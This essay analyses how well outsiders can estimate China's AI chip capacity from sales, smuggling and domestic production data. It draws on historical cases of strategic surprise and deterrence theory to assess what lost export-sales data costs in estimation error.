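Software can slow even chips that are in constant use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" compared with Nvidia's CUDA. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If Huawei's 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the 650,000 made by the end of 2025 amount to 390,000 H100e instead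 of the 500,000 in the total.

Developers have nonetheless begun to train on domestic hardware. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible. If Meituan is right, weak software makes training on Chinese chips slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

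Smuggled Nvidia chips have better software but no manufacturer support. ChinaTalk doubts how useful they are in large clusters, because Nvidia wouldn't repair them, though it leaves open whether other engineers could. It also argues that long-distance delays make rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training. This objection is weaker, because the chips that train a model exchange data mainly with each other inside one data centre, so its distance from China matters little. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

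Fast links between chips can make up for some of the weakness of each one. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs into a single system. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts each Ascend at only a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack of 72:

- 384 ÷ 72 × 1/3 = about 1.8 times the arithmetic speed

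Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as the comparable Nvidia system. Although the CloudMatrix is faster, it does less than half as much arithmetic for each unit of energy. A total in H100e would show its advantage in speed but not its higher electricity use.

Rated speed can be especially misleading for inference. When a model writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than doing arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore uses the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, the rate at which they can read and write data, as a rough measure of how many users they can serve. This total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year.

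Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index also covers communication between chips. Using it, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks in many steps, had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year. Capacity measured in H100e, which is based on 8-bit speed, had grown by a factor of only 2.6, so an analyst who used H100e alone would have underestimated the growth factor by nearly half.

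For China, the difference matters most with the H20, which has fast memory. Counting each of the 1.5 million H20s as equal to an H100 would raise China's two million H100e to about 3.3 million. But many of the newest chips elsewhere also have very fast memory, so China's share of the world's inference capacity isn't necessarily larger than its share of the world's arithmetic speed. To compare the shares, an analyst would have to apply the same inference measure to every country's chips.

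Comparisons between individual chips also depend on the measure. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's Ascend 950PR between an H100 and an H200 in performance, while Epoch AI gives it about half the rated speed of an H100 at 8 bits. Tom's Hardware says nobody can verify the claim that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as an H20, because the claim involves 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 doesn't support directly.

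### Why sales figures don't show military use

None of these totals measures how much computing power China's armed forces have. Epoch AI's ownership data groups together the chips that companies based in China bought, and Epoch AI warns that the category "does not mean Chinese government ownership of compute". Even a full list of buyers would not reveal this, because an army could rent chips from a commercial cloud company, and the same server could recommend videos and analyse drone footage on the same day.

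Data on who uses chips is much harder to find than data on who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers use for research, training and inference, but it gives no military total for any country.

The amount could also be far too small to notice. A military programme that used 10,000 H100e, more than enough to run many copies of a large model, would account for half a per cent of China's two million. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is more than a hundred times larger than that. A military laboratory's tender that listed the chips and their purpose would be much better evidence, although it would cover only that purchase.

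## How errors about a rival's strength lead to strategic surprise

The error in an estimate of China's total AI computing capacity could be large enough to hide a military programme or a year of unexpectedly fast growth. The harm depends largely on whether the government that made the error finds out in time. A strategic surprise is a rival's capability or act that has serious consequences and that a state failed to foresee in time to respond. Scholars have studied strategic surprise mostly through surprise attacks, and they blame missing information less often than one might expect.

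Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the usual starting point. Before Japan attacked in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages, and one message asked the consulate in Honolulu for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. This request was harder to recognise as a warning then than in hindsight, because Japanese consulates reported on ships in other ports too and many other clues pointed towards South-East Asia. Wohlstetter called clues to the real attack "signals" and irrelevant or misleading clues "noise". Collecting more information adds to both. Anyone estimating Huawei's output in 2025 had the same problem, with published figures ranging from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

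In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders. He found that the victims usually had some warning but responded too late. A response costs money, and a false alarm makes the next warning less believable. Israel took expensive precautions in the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops gathered again that October, Israel's leaders put off full mobilisation until the morning the war began.

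Michael Handel's "Technological Surprise in War" (1987) defines technological surprise as the use of a new weapon, or an old one in a new way, against an enemy who doesn't know about it or has no countermeasure ready. The advantage lasts until the enemy adapts, so a state that uses a weapon in small numbers may give away the secret for little gain. Britain had fewer than 50 tanks available when it first used them in September 1916. Similarly, a state with a powerful new AI model but few chips could run only a few copies of it.

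### Capacity, use and intent

A government can be right about how much hardware a rival has and still be surprised by what the rival does with it. In 1973, Israel knew roughly how many tanks Egypt had and could see them near the Suez Canal. It misjudged Egypt's intent because its intelligence officers believed that Egypt wouldn't start a war without better long-range aircraft and missiles.

| What a state misjudges | Example | What chip sales can show |
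|---|---|---|
| How much the rival has | Soviet missiles, 1958–61 | A range for the total |
| What the rival does with it | DeepSeek's models, 2025 | A loose upper limit |
| What the rival intends | Egypt's attack, 1973 | Almost nothing |

Sales data therefore helps mainly with surprise about capacity. It can help a little with the other two, since a country without enough chips can't carry out a plan that needs them.

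### Turning an error into months

Analysts can make an error of half a million H100e easier to judge by converting it into time. If capacity doubles every T months, a rival with k times the estimated capacity reached the estimated level T × log2(k) months earlier than analysts think, where log2(k) is the number of doublings needed to grow k-fold.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months. With that figure:

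- error in months = 9 × log2(k)

| True capacity ÷ estimate | Error in months |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.25 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 30 |

Smuggling is the largest single uncertainty in estimates of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips account for between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, which puts the total in the country at the end of 2025 between 1.49 million and 2.8 million H100e.

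- Ratio: 2.8 ÷ 1.49 = 1.88
- Error: 9 × log2(1.88) = 8.2 months

An official who believed the low figure when the high one was true would underestimate China by about eight months. One who believed the median of 660,000 would underestimate China by 5.3 months if the high figure were true and overestimate it by 2.9 months if the low one were.

The calculation treats the 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production as exact. It also leaves out rented chips and chips made by the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Including the smaller chipmakers' 204,000 H100e would cut the gap to 7.4 months, because smuggling would make up a smaller share of the total. ChinaTalk includes rentals, and its interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e corresponds to a gap of almost 13 months.

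The most doubtful assumption is that China's capacity doubles every nine months. That rate describes new supply worldwide, and Epoch AI found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time, so their capacity must have been growing more slowly than the world's. If China had two million H100e at the end of 2025 and in 2026 added only Huawei's expected 880,000, plus 480,000 from smuggling at the previous year's pace, its capacity would grow 68% that year and double in about 16 months. The gap between the low and high smuggling figures would then equal over 14 months of growth instead of eight. The same percentage error means a longer surprise when the rival is growing slowly, because the rival takes longer to grow by that percentage.

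The growth rate also changes from year to year. Epoch AI says that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, doubling in under five months. It sees some sign of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant.

Other measures of AI capacity grow faster than rated speed. The world's capacity for agentic inference doubled in about five and a half months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing used to train the most notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, doubling every six months. On either measure, an error of a factor of 1.88 equals only five to five and a half months of growth.

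Old data produces the same kind of error as a bad estimate. If capacity doubles every nine months, a figure that was correct four months ago is now too low by a factor of 1.36, and one that was correct a year ago is too low by a factor of 2.5.

Uncertainty about smuggling changes the estimated American lead by about eight months, which is a long time in AI development but much less than the lead itself. If the United States had 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had about 14.4 million. If American capacity doubled every nine months, it reached China's end-of-2025 level about 21 months earlier if smuggling was high, and 29 or 30 months earlier if it was low. The true gaps are somewhat shorter, because capacity grew faster in 2023. An error about smuggling could mislead an American official about the size of the lead, but it could hardly hide China overtaking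 the United States.

### Counting German tanks

The best-known success in estimating a rival's output is the Allied count of German tanks in the Second World War. German manufacturers stamped serial numbers on tanks and their parts, and Allied analysts collected the numbers from captured equipment. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, economists who worked on the count, described this method in "An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II" (1947).

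In the simplest case, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N. If the Allies capture k tanks and the highest number among them is m, a good estimate of N is:

- N = m + m ÷ k − 1

Suppose an army captures five enemy tanks and the highest serial number is 80. The estimated total is 80 + 80/5 − 1 = 95. The gaps between serial numbers are equal on average, so the gap above the highest is probably about as large as the gaps below it. The typical error is about 17 per cent with five tanks and 5 per cent with 20.

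In practice, the work was harder because manufacturers skipped serial numbers and assigned them in blocks. After the war, Ruggles and Brodie could compare the monthly production estimates with German records.

| Month | From serial numbers | From conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

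The conventional estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times too high. Of the three estimates based on serial numbers, one was 39 per cent too high and two were within about 10 per cent of the true figure. For a quantity that doubles every nine months, an eightfold error would equal 27 months of growth, and a 39 per cent error about four months.

The serial numbers were good evidence because German factories used them for their own purposes, such as keeping track of parts, and not to impress or mislead the Allies. The sample came from the battlefield, so the Germans hadn't selected it, and the analysts could calculate how far off an estimate from a sample of that size was likely to be. Conventional intelligence relied more on agents, prisoners and guesses about industrial capacity, and it had no comparable measure of its error.

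Cambricon's unit sales come closest to this standard among the figures for Chinese chips, since the company counts its own products for its own accounts. The smuggling estimates look more like conventional intelligence. Serial numbers from smuggled servers would help, but an outsider can't get a random sample of the servers, and a manufacturer that expects outsiders to read the serial numbers can scramble them.

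### Bombers, missiles and roubles

In the 1950s American analysts had few physical counts of Soviet weapons, and they twice badly overestimated how many there were. The usual account of the "bomber gap" begins with a Moscow air display in July 1955. Ten new Bison bombers flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts then forecast as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, but the force levelled off at fewer than 200.

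The "missile gap" followed the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to deploy 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, analysts had photographs from the first spy satellites and had lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number was about four.

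In the missile estimate, analysts predicted what Soviet industry would build from what it could build. The same mistake is easy to make when estimating AI chip production from chipmaking equipment, because SMIC uses most of its advanced wafers for other products.

These overestimates did harm even though the United States was never caught unprepared. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it knew by late 1961 that the United States was ahead. The overestimates were only one cause of this build-up, along with Sputnik and rivalry between the armed services. The Soviet Union was then far behind, which many historians count among its reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

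The CIA made a different mistake about Soviet defence spending. It had counted weapons and multiplied them by estimated rouble prices, which turned out to be much too low. In 1976 it raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. Its count of tanks and missiles hardly changed, but the correction meant that Soviet defence factories were less efficient than the CIA had thought, and the burden on the economy heavier.

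Whereas the CIA estimated Soviet defense spending from counts of weapons and their prices, chip analysts estimate the number of chips from sales revenue, so assuming too low a price makes their count too high. Readers can mistake a revised estimate for a sudden build-up, as some did when the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet spending in 1976. For example, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity in January 2026, but Google had not suddenly acquired more chips.

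### A phone, an order and a language model

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, more advanced than American controls were meant to allow. Many people in Washington were surprised, although TechInsights had published a report in July 2022 of a chip from a similar SMIC process in a bitcoin-mining machine. Raimondo said she had seen no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

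Her reply separates the quality of a factory's best chip from the number it can make. The phone was evidence of the quality but revealed little about the number. No one could have foreseen the phone from AI chip sales, because it contained no AI chip that a foreign company had sold. Sales of chipmaking equipment to SMIC were a better clue.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, caused a bigger shock in January 2025 with its R1 model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research group that favours tighter export controls, says DeepSeek's rise surprised many policymakers after it had become clear to the technical community. That is closer to the kind of failure Betts describes than to a lack of information.

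The number of chips DeepSeek had does not seem to explain the surprise, because anyone with a rough record of Nvidia's sales would have known that China had more than enough hardware. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s. Chinese customers had bought about 116,000 H800s, so the final training run needed less than 2 per cent of them. According to IFP, most of the chips behind both models were H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally.

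Outsiders had misjudged DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours for V3, while Meta had used 30.8 million H100-hours a few months earlier for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on many tests. An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek needed as much computing as Meta would have been wrong by a factor of 11, equivalent to 31 months of growth in capacity. The entire uncertainty about smuggling is equivalent to only about eight months of growth. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. Even so, the error about efficiency was far larger than any plausible error about China's stock of H800s.

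Sales data was more useful a few months later, when orders gave a government early enough warning of added capacity to act on it. According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip. The American government imposed its licence requirement in April 2025, before Nvidia could deliver most of them.

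The warning was clear only to someone who measured the order by inference performance. The order came to about 190,000 H100 equivalents by rated speed but eight times that at inference, because IFP considers an H20 20 per cent faster than an H100 for that work. IFP says AI industry researchers had recognised the importance of inference chips almost a year before its paper, but the export rules still allowed the H20.

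A slow response can also give the rival time to prepare. IFP says American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months in advance, which gave Huawei time to build its stockpile.

### LineShine and the choice to disclose

TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November, relying on owners to submit their results. According to Maruccia's *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026), China stopped submitting its most capable machines in 2023 as relations with the United States worsened. On 23 June 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as previously unlisted. It was still first on 16 November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China.

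People who followed only the ranking were surprised, though readers of the trade press had less reason to be. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) indicates that descriptions of the machine and its processor had appeared earlier in the year, so Maruccia's phrase "previously unannounced" is an overstatement.

LineShine is also weaker evidence about AI computing capacity than its rank suggests. The ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulations, and LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops (about 2.2 million trillion operations per second). Most AI work uses numbers with fewer bits. On TOP500's mixed-precision test, which allows such numbers, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half the speed of the American machine El Capitan.

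An H100 is rated at about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so 7.92 exaflops equals the full rated speed of about 7,900 H100s. Real clusters run below their rated speed. If H100s ran at half their rated speed on this test, it would take about 16,000 of them to match LineShine. That would still be less than 1 per cent of China's two million H100e, so an analyst who missed the machine would have underestimated China's AI capacity by a few days of growth.

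Its memory may be more informative. The machine has 13,789,440 processor cores, at 304 per processor, or 45,360 processors. Maruccia reports that each processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this the first high-bandwidth memory that China has developed itself.

- 45,360 × 32 gigabytes = about 1.45 million gigabytes
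- 1.45 million ÷ 128 gigabytes per Ascend 910C = about 11,300 chips

If the claim is true, a Chinese manufacturer can make more than laboratory samples of this memory. But the total would supply only a tiny part of Huawei's yearly output, so the claim doesn't contradict reports that no Chinese company could yet make the memory in volume.

Experts cited in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the machine's result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. An analyst quoted by Global Times attributed China's earlier reluctance to enter machines to foreign sanctions and caution about disclosure. Both explanations imply that the list shows what China wants others to see, so the absence of other big Chinese machines in November is poor evidence that none exists.

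### Why uncertainty can lead to conflict

The 1955 flypast made a force look bigger than it was, and the years of missing TOP500 entries may have made one look smaller. James Fearon explained how such behaviour can lead to war in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). He asked why two sides sometimes fail to find a peaceful settlement, given that war harms both and there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

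Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and A would win a war with probability p. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b.

- A expects p − a from a war, so it will accept any share above that.
- B expects to keep 1 − p − b, so it will give A any share up to p + b.

If both states think A has a 0.5 chance of winning and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. Suppose instead that A thinks its chance is 0.7 and B thinks A's chance is 0.4. A insists on at least 0.6, and B offers at most 0.5, so no settlement is possible. The same is true whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than the two states' combined losses from war.

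The states could avoid the problem by telling each other how strong they are, but neither has a good reason to believe the other. A weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may hide what it has because an enemy who knows about a weapon can prepare against it. Evidence that a rival doesn't control, such as a foreign seller's accounts, can therefore bring the two estimates closer together when the rivals' own statements can't.

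Better counts don't remove every cause of war in Fearon's account. A state that expects to fall behind may attack while it is still ahead, because its rival can't make a binding promise not to use its future advantage. An accurate forecast could strengthen that temptation. A government that learned its rival's AI computing capacity would overtake its own in two years might have more reason to act now than one that didn't know.

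### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a proposal on a similar fear. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks on a training run and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. Each state holds back from such a bid because it expects the others to sabotage it.

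The threat works only if rivals can find a dangerous project before it succeeds. They need to know where it is, how far along it is, and whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial project. The paper relies on espionage for much of this information and also proposes AI-assisted inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones.

A chip total could at most provide a first test of whether a rival has the hardware. For China, even that test is imprecise, because the low and high smuggling estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e, nearly the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre. A secret project of that size at a single site would need more than a gigawatt of power, even with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, so satellites would probably reveal it. A smaller project might escape notice, and analysts can badly misjudge how much hardware a given result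 requires, as DeepSeek's 2,048 chips showed.

Mistakes in either direction could make this kind of deterrence fail. A government that underestimates its rival may not look for the project until it is too late to stop it, and the rival, knowing this, has less reason to hold back. A government that overestimates its rival may mistake a data centre running recommendation software for a bid for dominance and attack it. The overestimates of the 1950s led the United States to build more bombers and missiles than it needed, but this took years and left time to correct the error, which a government would not have after sabotaging the wrong data centre.

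## Whether losing sales data makes surprise more likely

Legal chip sales have supplied some of the best evidence about China's computing capacity, and since April 2025 they have been small and irregular. Whether this makes strategic surprise more likely depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Outsiders can measure legal chip sales better than the other channels.
2. When legal sales stop, the rival gets its computing power through channels that are harder to measure.
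3. A larger error about the rival's capacity makes surprise more likely.
4. Continued sales are therefore worth something as information, apart from the money they earn.

The argument has to be pieced together from several sources. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* comes closest to making all of it. It says that export controls have reduced what American firms can see of China's chip industry, and it reports the view of supporters of H200 sales that staying in the market preserves American insight into Chinese AI. It doesn't apply this to a count of chips. Epoch AI's estimates provide most of the evidence for the first two steps of the argument. The third step draws on *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The paper predicts that China will hide both its strengths and its weaknesses.

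### How well outsiders measured legal sales

The H20 best supports the claim that legal sales are easy to measure. Nvidia reported the chip's revenue separately for the spring of 2025, so only the price was uncertain, and the number sold can be estimated to within about 14 per cent. The range for smuggled chips is much wider, with the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval five and a half times the bottom.

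Earlier legal sales are much less certain. CSIS puts Chinese purchases of the A800 and H800 at 790,000 chips, while ChinaTalk's figure, from Epoch AI's data, is about 237,000. Both count chips that Nvidia designed for China and sold there legally, so at least one is badly wrong. If both counts have the same mix of the two models, the gap equals about 350,000 H100e, more computing capacity than all the H20s that China bought.

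Legal chip sales to China are easy to measure only if the seller reports them separately. A Chinese chipmaker's sales can be just as easy to measure if the company publishes them, as Cambricon does. Legal purchases from Nvidia are still easier to count than smuggled chips, rented chips or Huawei's output, which together make up most of what Chinese firms use.

The argument needs only a good count of chips for the country as a whole, which answers the objection that sales data never showed who used them. Even an honest record of a sale to Alibaba doesn't show what Alibaba does with the chip, but H20 sales did provide a national count. Because the H200 is sold globally, its sales provide one only when Nvidia chooses to disclose how many went to China.

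### How the record broke up

The United States interrupted Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the chip. The restriction blocked $2.5 billion of shipments that quarter, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*.

Nvidia's H20 sales to China did not recover after the American government began issuing licences in July 2025. A few Chinese customers received licences, but Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion the next quarter if political obstacles eased. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* puts the actual figure at $50 million. By then, Chinese regulators had barred companies from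 buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

After President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025, Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the chips, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. In late February 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the company had not yet earned any revenue from these sales and did not know how many of the chips China would let in, as Sabah's *Nvidia, Çin’deki gelir kaybını telafi edemedi* (2026) reports.

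Then some sales came through. In August 2026 Nvidia issued a forecast that assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, but it went on to sell $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the quarter to 25 October. ServerNews gives a price of about $27,000 per H200:

- $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips

That fits other reports reasonably well. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

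On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Her statement is better evidence that shipments have ended than Nvidia's latest forecast, which Mint reports excludes data-centre compute revenue from China. The August forecast also excluded that revenue, and $2.4 billion of sales followed.

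The accounts contain little about the largest group of H200s near China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, reports that about 600,000 of them are in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter, so those sales can't include most of them. Nvidia may still own the chips, or it may have sold them earlier or to companies that it doesn't class as Chinese. If Beijing let them all in, China's two million H100e would grow by 30 per cent, more than three months of growth at the worldwide rate. Outsiders know about this possibility from Reuters' unnamed sources, not from sales data.

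Legal sales haven't disappeared completely. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The card is weaker and complies with the export rules. A card just below the 4,800 TPP threshold counts as 0.3 H100e, so three million could add up to 900,000 H100e. If Nvidia delivers them, outsiders will again have a large legal channel to measure, although they will have to guess how many of the cards run AI models.

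The November halt may matter less than it seems. Chandy Ye, a lawyer quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia says no longer shipping 'Hopper' AI chips to China*, expects little practical effect because Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H200 since January. The main loss of sales data came in the spring of 2025.

There is some evidence that buyers turned to smugglers when legal sales stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reports that a rush for banned chips, worth at least $1 billion, followed the H20 restriction and eased once Nvidia said licences were coming. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether the trade picked up again when H20 sales did not resume.

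Prices since then suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. The increase makes it harder to estimate smuggling from dealers' revenue, because a billion dollars would buy about 8,900 H200s at the new price and 26,700 at the old one.

The controls have also deprived the United States of information that never appeared in sales figures. Triolo says American companies had to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, which drastically reduced what the industry knew about manufacturing there. Those employees could have helped estimate the share of working dies, the most uncertain number in any calculation of Huawei's output.

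### Moving 200,000 H100e from legal sales to smuggling

Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 show how much a lost sales record could widen the error. They imply about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production, plus a median estimate of 660,000 from smuggling. If smugglers had supplied another 200,000 H100e in place of legal sellers, the sales record would have lost about as much capacity as all the H20s China bought.

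The median for smuggling rises to 860,000. If its error stays the same in percentage terms, the ends of the 90% interval are still 0.44 and 2.42 times the median:

- Legal and domestic chips: 1.2 million − 200,000 = 1 million
- Smuggled chips, low: 860,000 × 0.44 = about 380,000
- Smuggled chips, high: 860,000 × 2.42 = about 2.08 million
- Total: 1.38 million to 3.08 million

The original interval ran from 1.49 million to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.86 million. The new interval has the same median but is about 30 per cent wider. If capacity doubles every nine months, growing from the low end to the high end would take 8.2 months for the original interval and 10.5 months for the new one.

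This calculation assumes that the estimates of old and new smuggling share the same error. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the interval would be only about 1.47 million to 2.84 million, or 8.5 months. The wider interval is more realistic because an analyst who misjudges the detection rate gets both estimates wrong in the same direction. Both calculations treat the legal and domestic figures as exact, but the dispute over the A800 and H800 shows that they are uncertain.

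Smugglers may also fail to replace all the lost chips. The next table changes only how much of the 200,000 H100e they replace, and keeps the percentage error in the smuggling estimate constant.

| Share that smugglers replace | Median total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.86 million | 1.49–2.80 million |
| All | 1.86 million | 1.38–3.08 million |
| Half | 1.76 million | 1.33–2.84 million |
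| None | 1.66 million | 1.29–2.60 million |

A government that fears underestimating China should pay most attention to the top of the interval. Ending legal sales raises the top only if smugglers replace more than about 41 per cent of the lost capacity. If they replace less, the government is less certain about the total, but the worst case it has to prepare for is lower.

The H20 restriction offers a rough test. Nvidia's $2.5 billion of blocked shipments and $8 billion of expected lost sales total $10.5 billion, or about 920,000 H20s at $11,400 each. Those chips would have added about 138,000 H100e. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of dealers' sales into about 44,000 H100e, which is 32 per cent of the lost capacity. The true replacement rate could be higher, because reporters found only part of the trade, or lower, because smugglers would have brought in some of those chips anyway. The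 estimate is too close to 41 per cent to tell whether the worst case rose or fell.

Chips from other sources could also replace the lost sales. Triolo argues that the controls have sped up China's development of its own chips, which would move computing capacity into another channel that outsiders measure poorly. But Huawei can't freely raise production to meet extra demand while a memory shortage limits its output.

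### When a wider range would matter

CSIS suggests that the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen. It gives no data for that delay, but if capacity doubles every nine months, a two-year-old figure would be too low by a factor of more than six.

The examples in the CSIS paper have little to do with chip sales, however. In them, China hides large computing clusters inside aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near big hydroelectric dams, where their electricity use would look normal. A country could buy every chip openly and still build such a site in secret. With a good sales record, analysts would at least know how many chips they hadn't located. But they already haven't located most of China's chips, so a few hundred thousand more would hardly stand out.

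CSIS also argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one developer to keep up with the leading American ones. It put the largest American training runs at the time at about 100,000 processors. China would have more than enough computing capacity for a cluster of 100,000 H100s whether its total was 1.38 million or 3.08 million H100e. On this measure, moving 200,000 H100e into smuggling makes no important difference.

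Errors in estimating China's computing capacity matter more when a project would need close to all of it. CSIS expects that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. If a project needed two million H100e, an official with an interval of 1.38 million to 3.08 million could not say whether China had enough hardware. An interval of 1.7 million to 1.9 million would show that it did not. Good sales data should therefore matter more if training runs keep getting larger, and less if developers find ways to use less computing power, as DeepSeek did.

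### What the information costs

Selling chips to a rival in order to count them also adds to the capacity being measured. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined this effect for the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip that would have had half the performance of the B300 at about half the price and been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. IFP, which favours tight controls, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if exports and smuggling both stopped, but less than four times as much if Nvidia sold the B30A to China. In the most extreme case, where other American companies also sold comparable chips, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

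The figure of 31 assumes no smuggling, so it is not a fair starting point for judging the value of information. IFP also modelled a ban in which smugglers take 4 per cent of American chips, which reduces the advantage to between 11 and 12 times. The table compares this case with IFP's mildest case for B30A sales. The ranges in brackets are a rough addition to IFP's figures. They use Epoch AI's percentage error for smuggling and, for legal sales, an error of 15 per cent, which is the size of Epoch AI's error on Blackwell.

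| Policy in 2026 | China's new capacity, in B300-equivalents | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 times |
| Ban, 4% smuggled | 443,000 (288,000–835,000) | 12 times (6–18) |
| B30A sales | 1.29 million (1.12–1.46 million) | 4 times (3.5–4.6) |

If B30A sales were allowed, American officials would know the size of their lead much more precisely. But even the highest estimate of China's computing capacity under a leaky ban is well below the lowest estimate with sales. Officials who wanted to avoid an unpleasant surprise would therefore have no reason to allow sales in order to get a more precise estimate.

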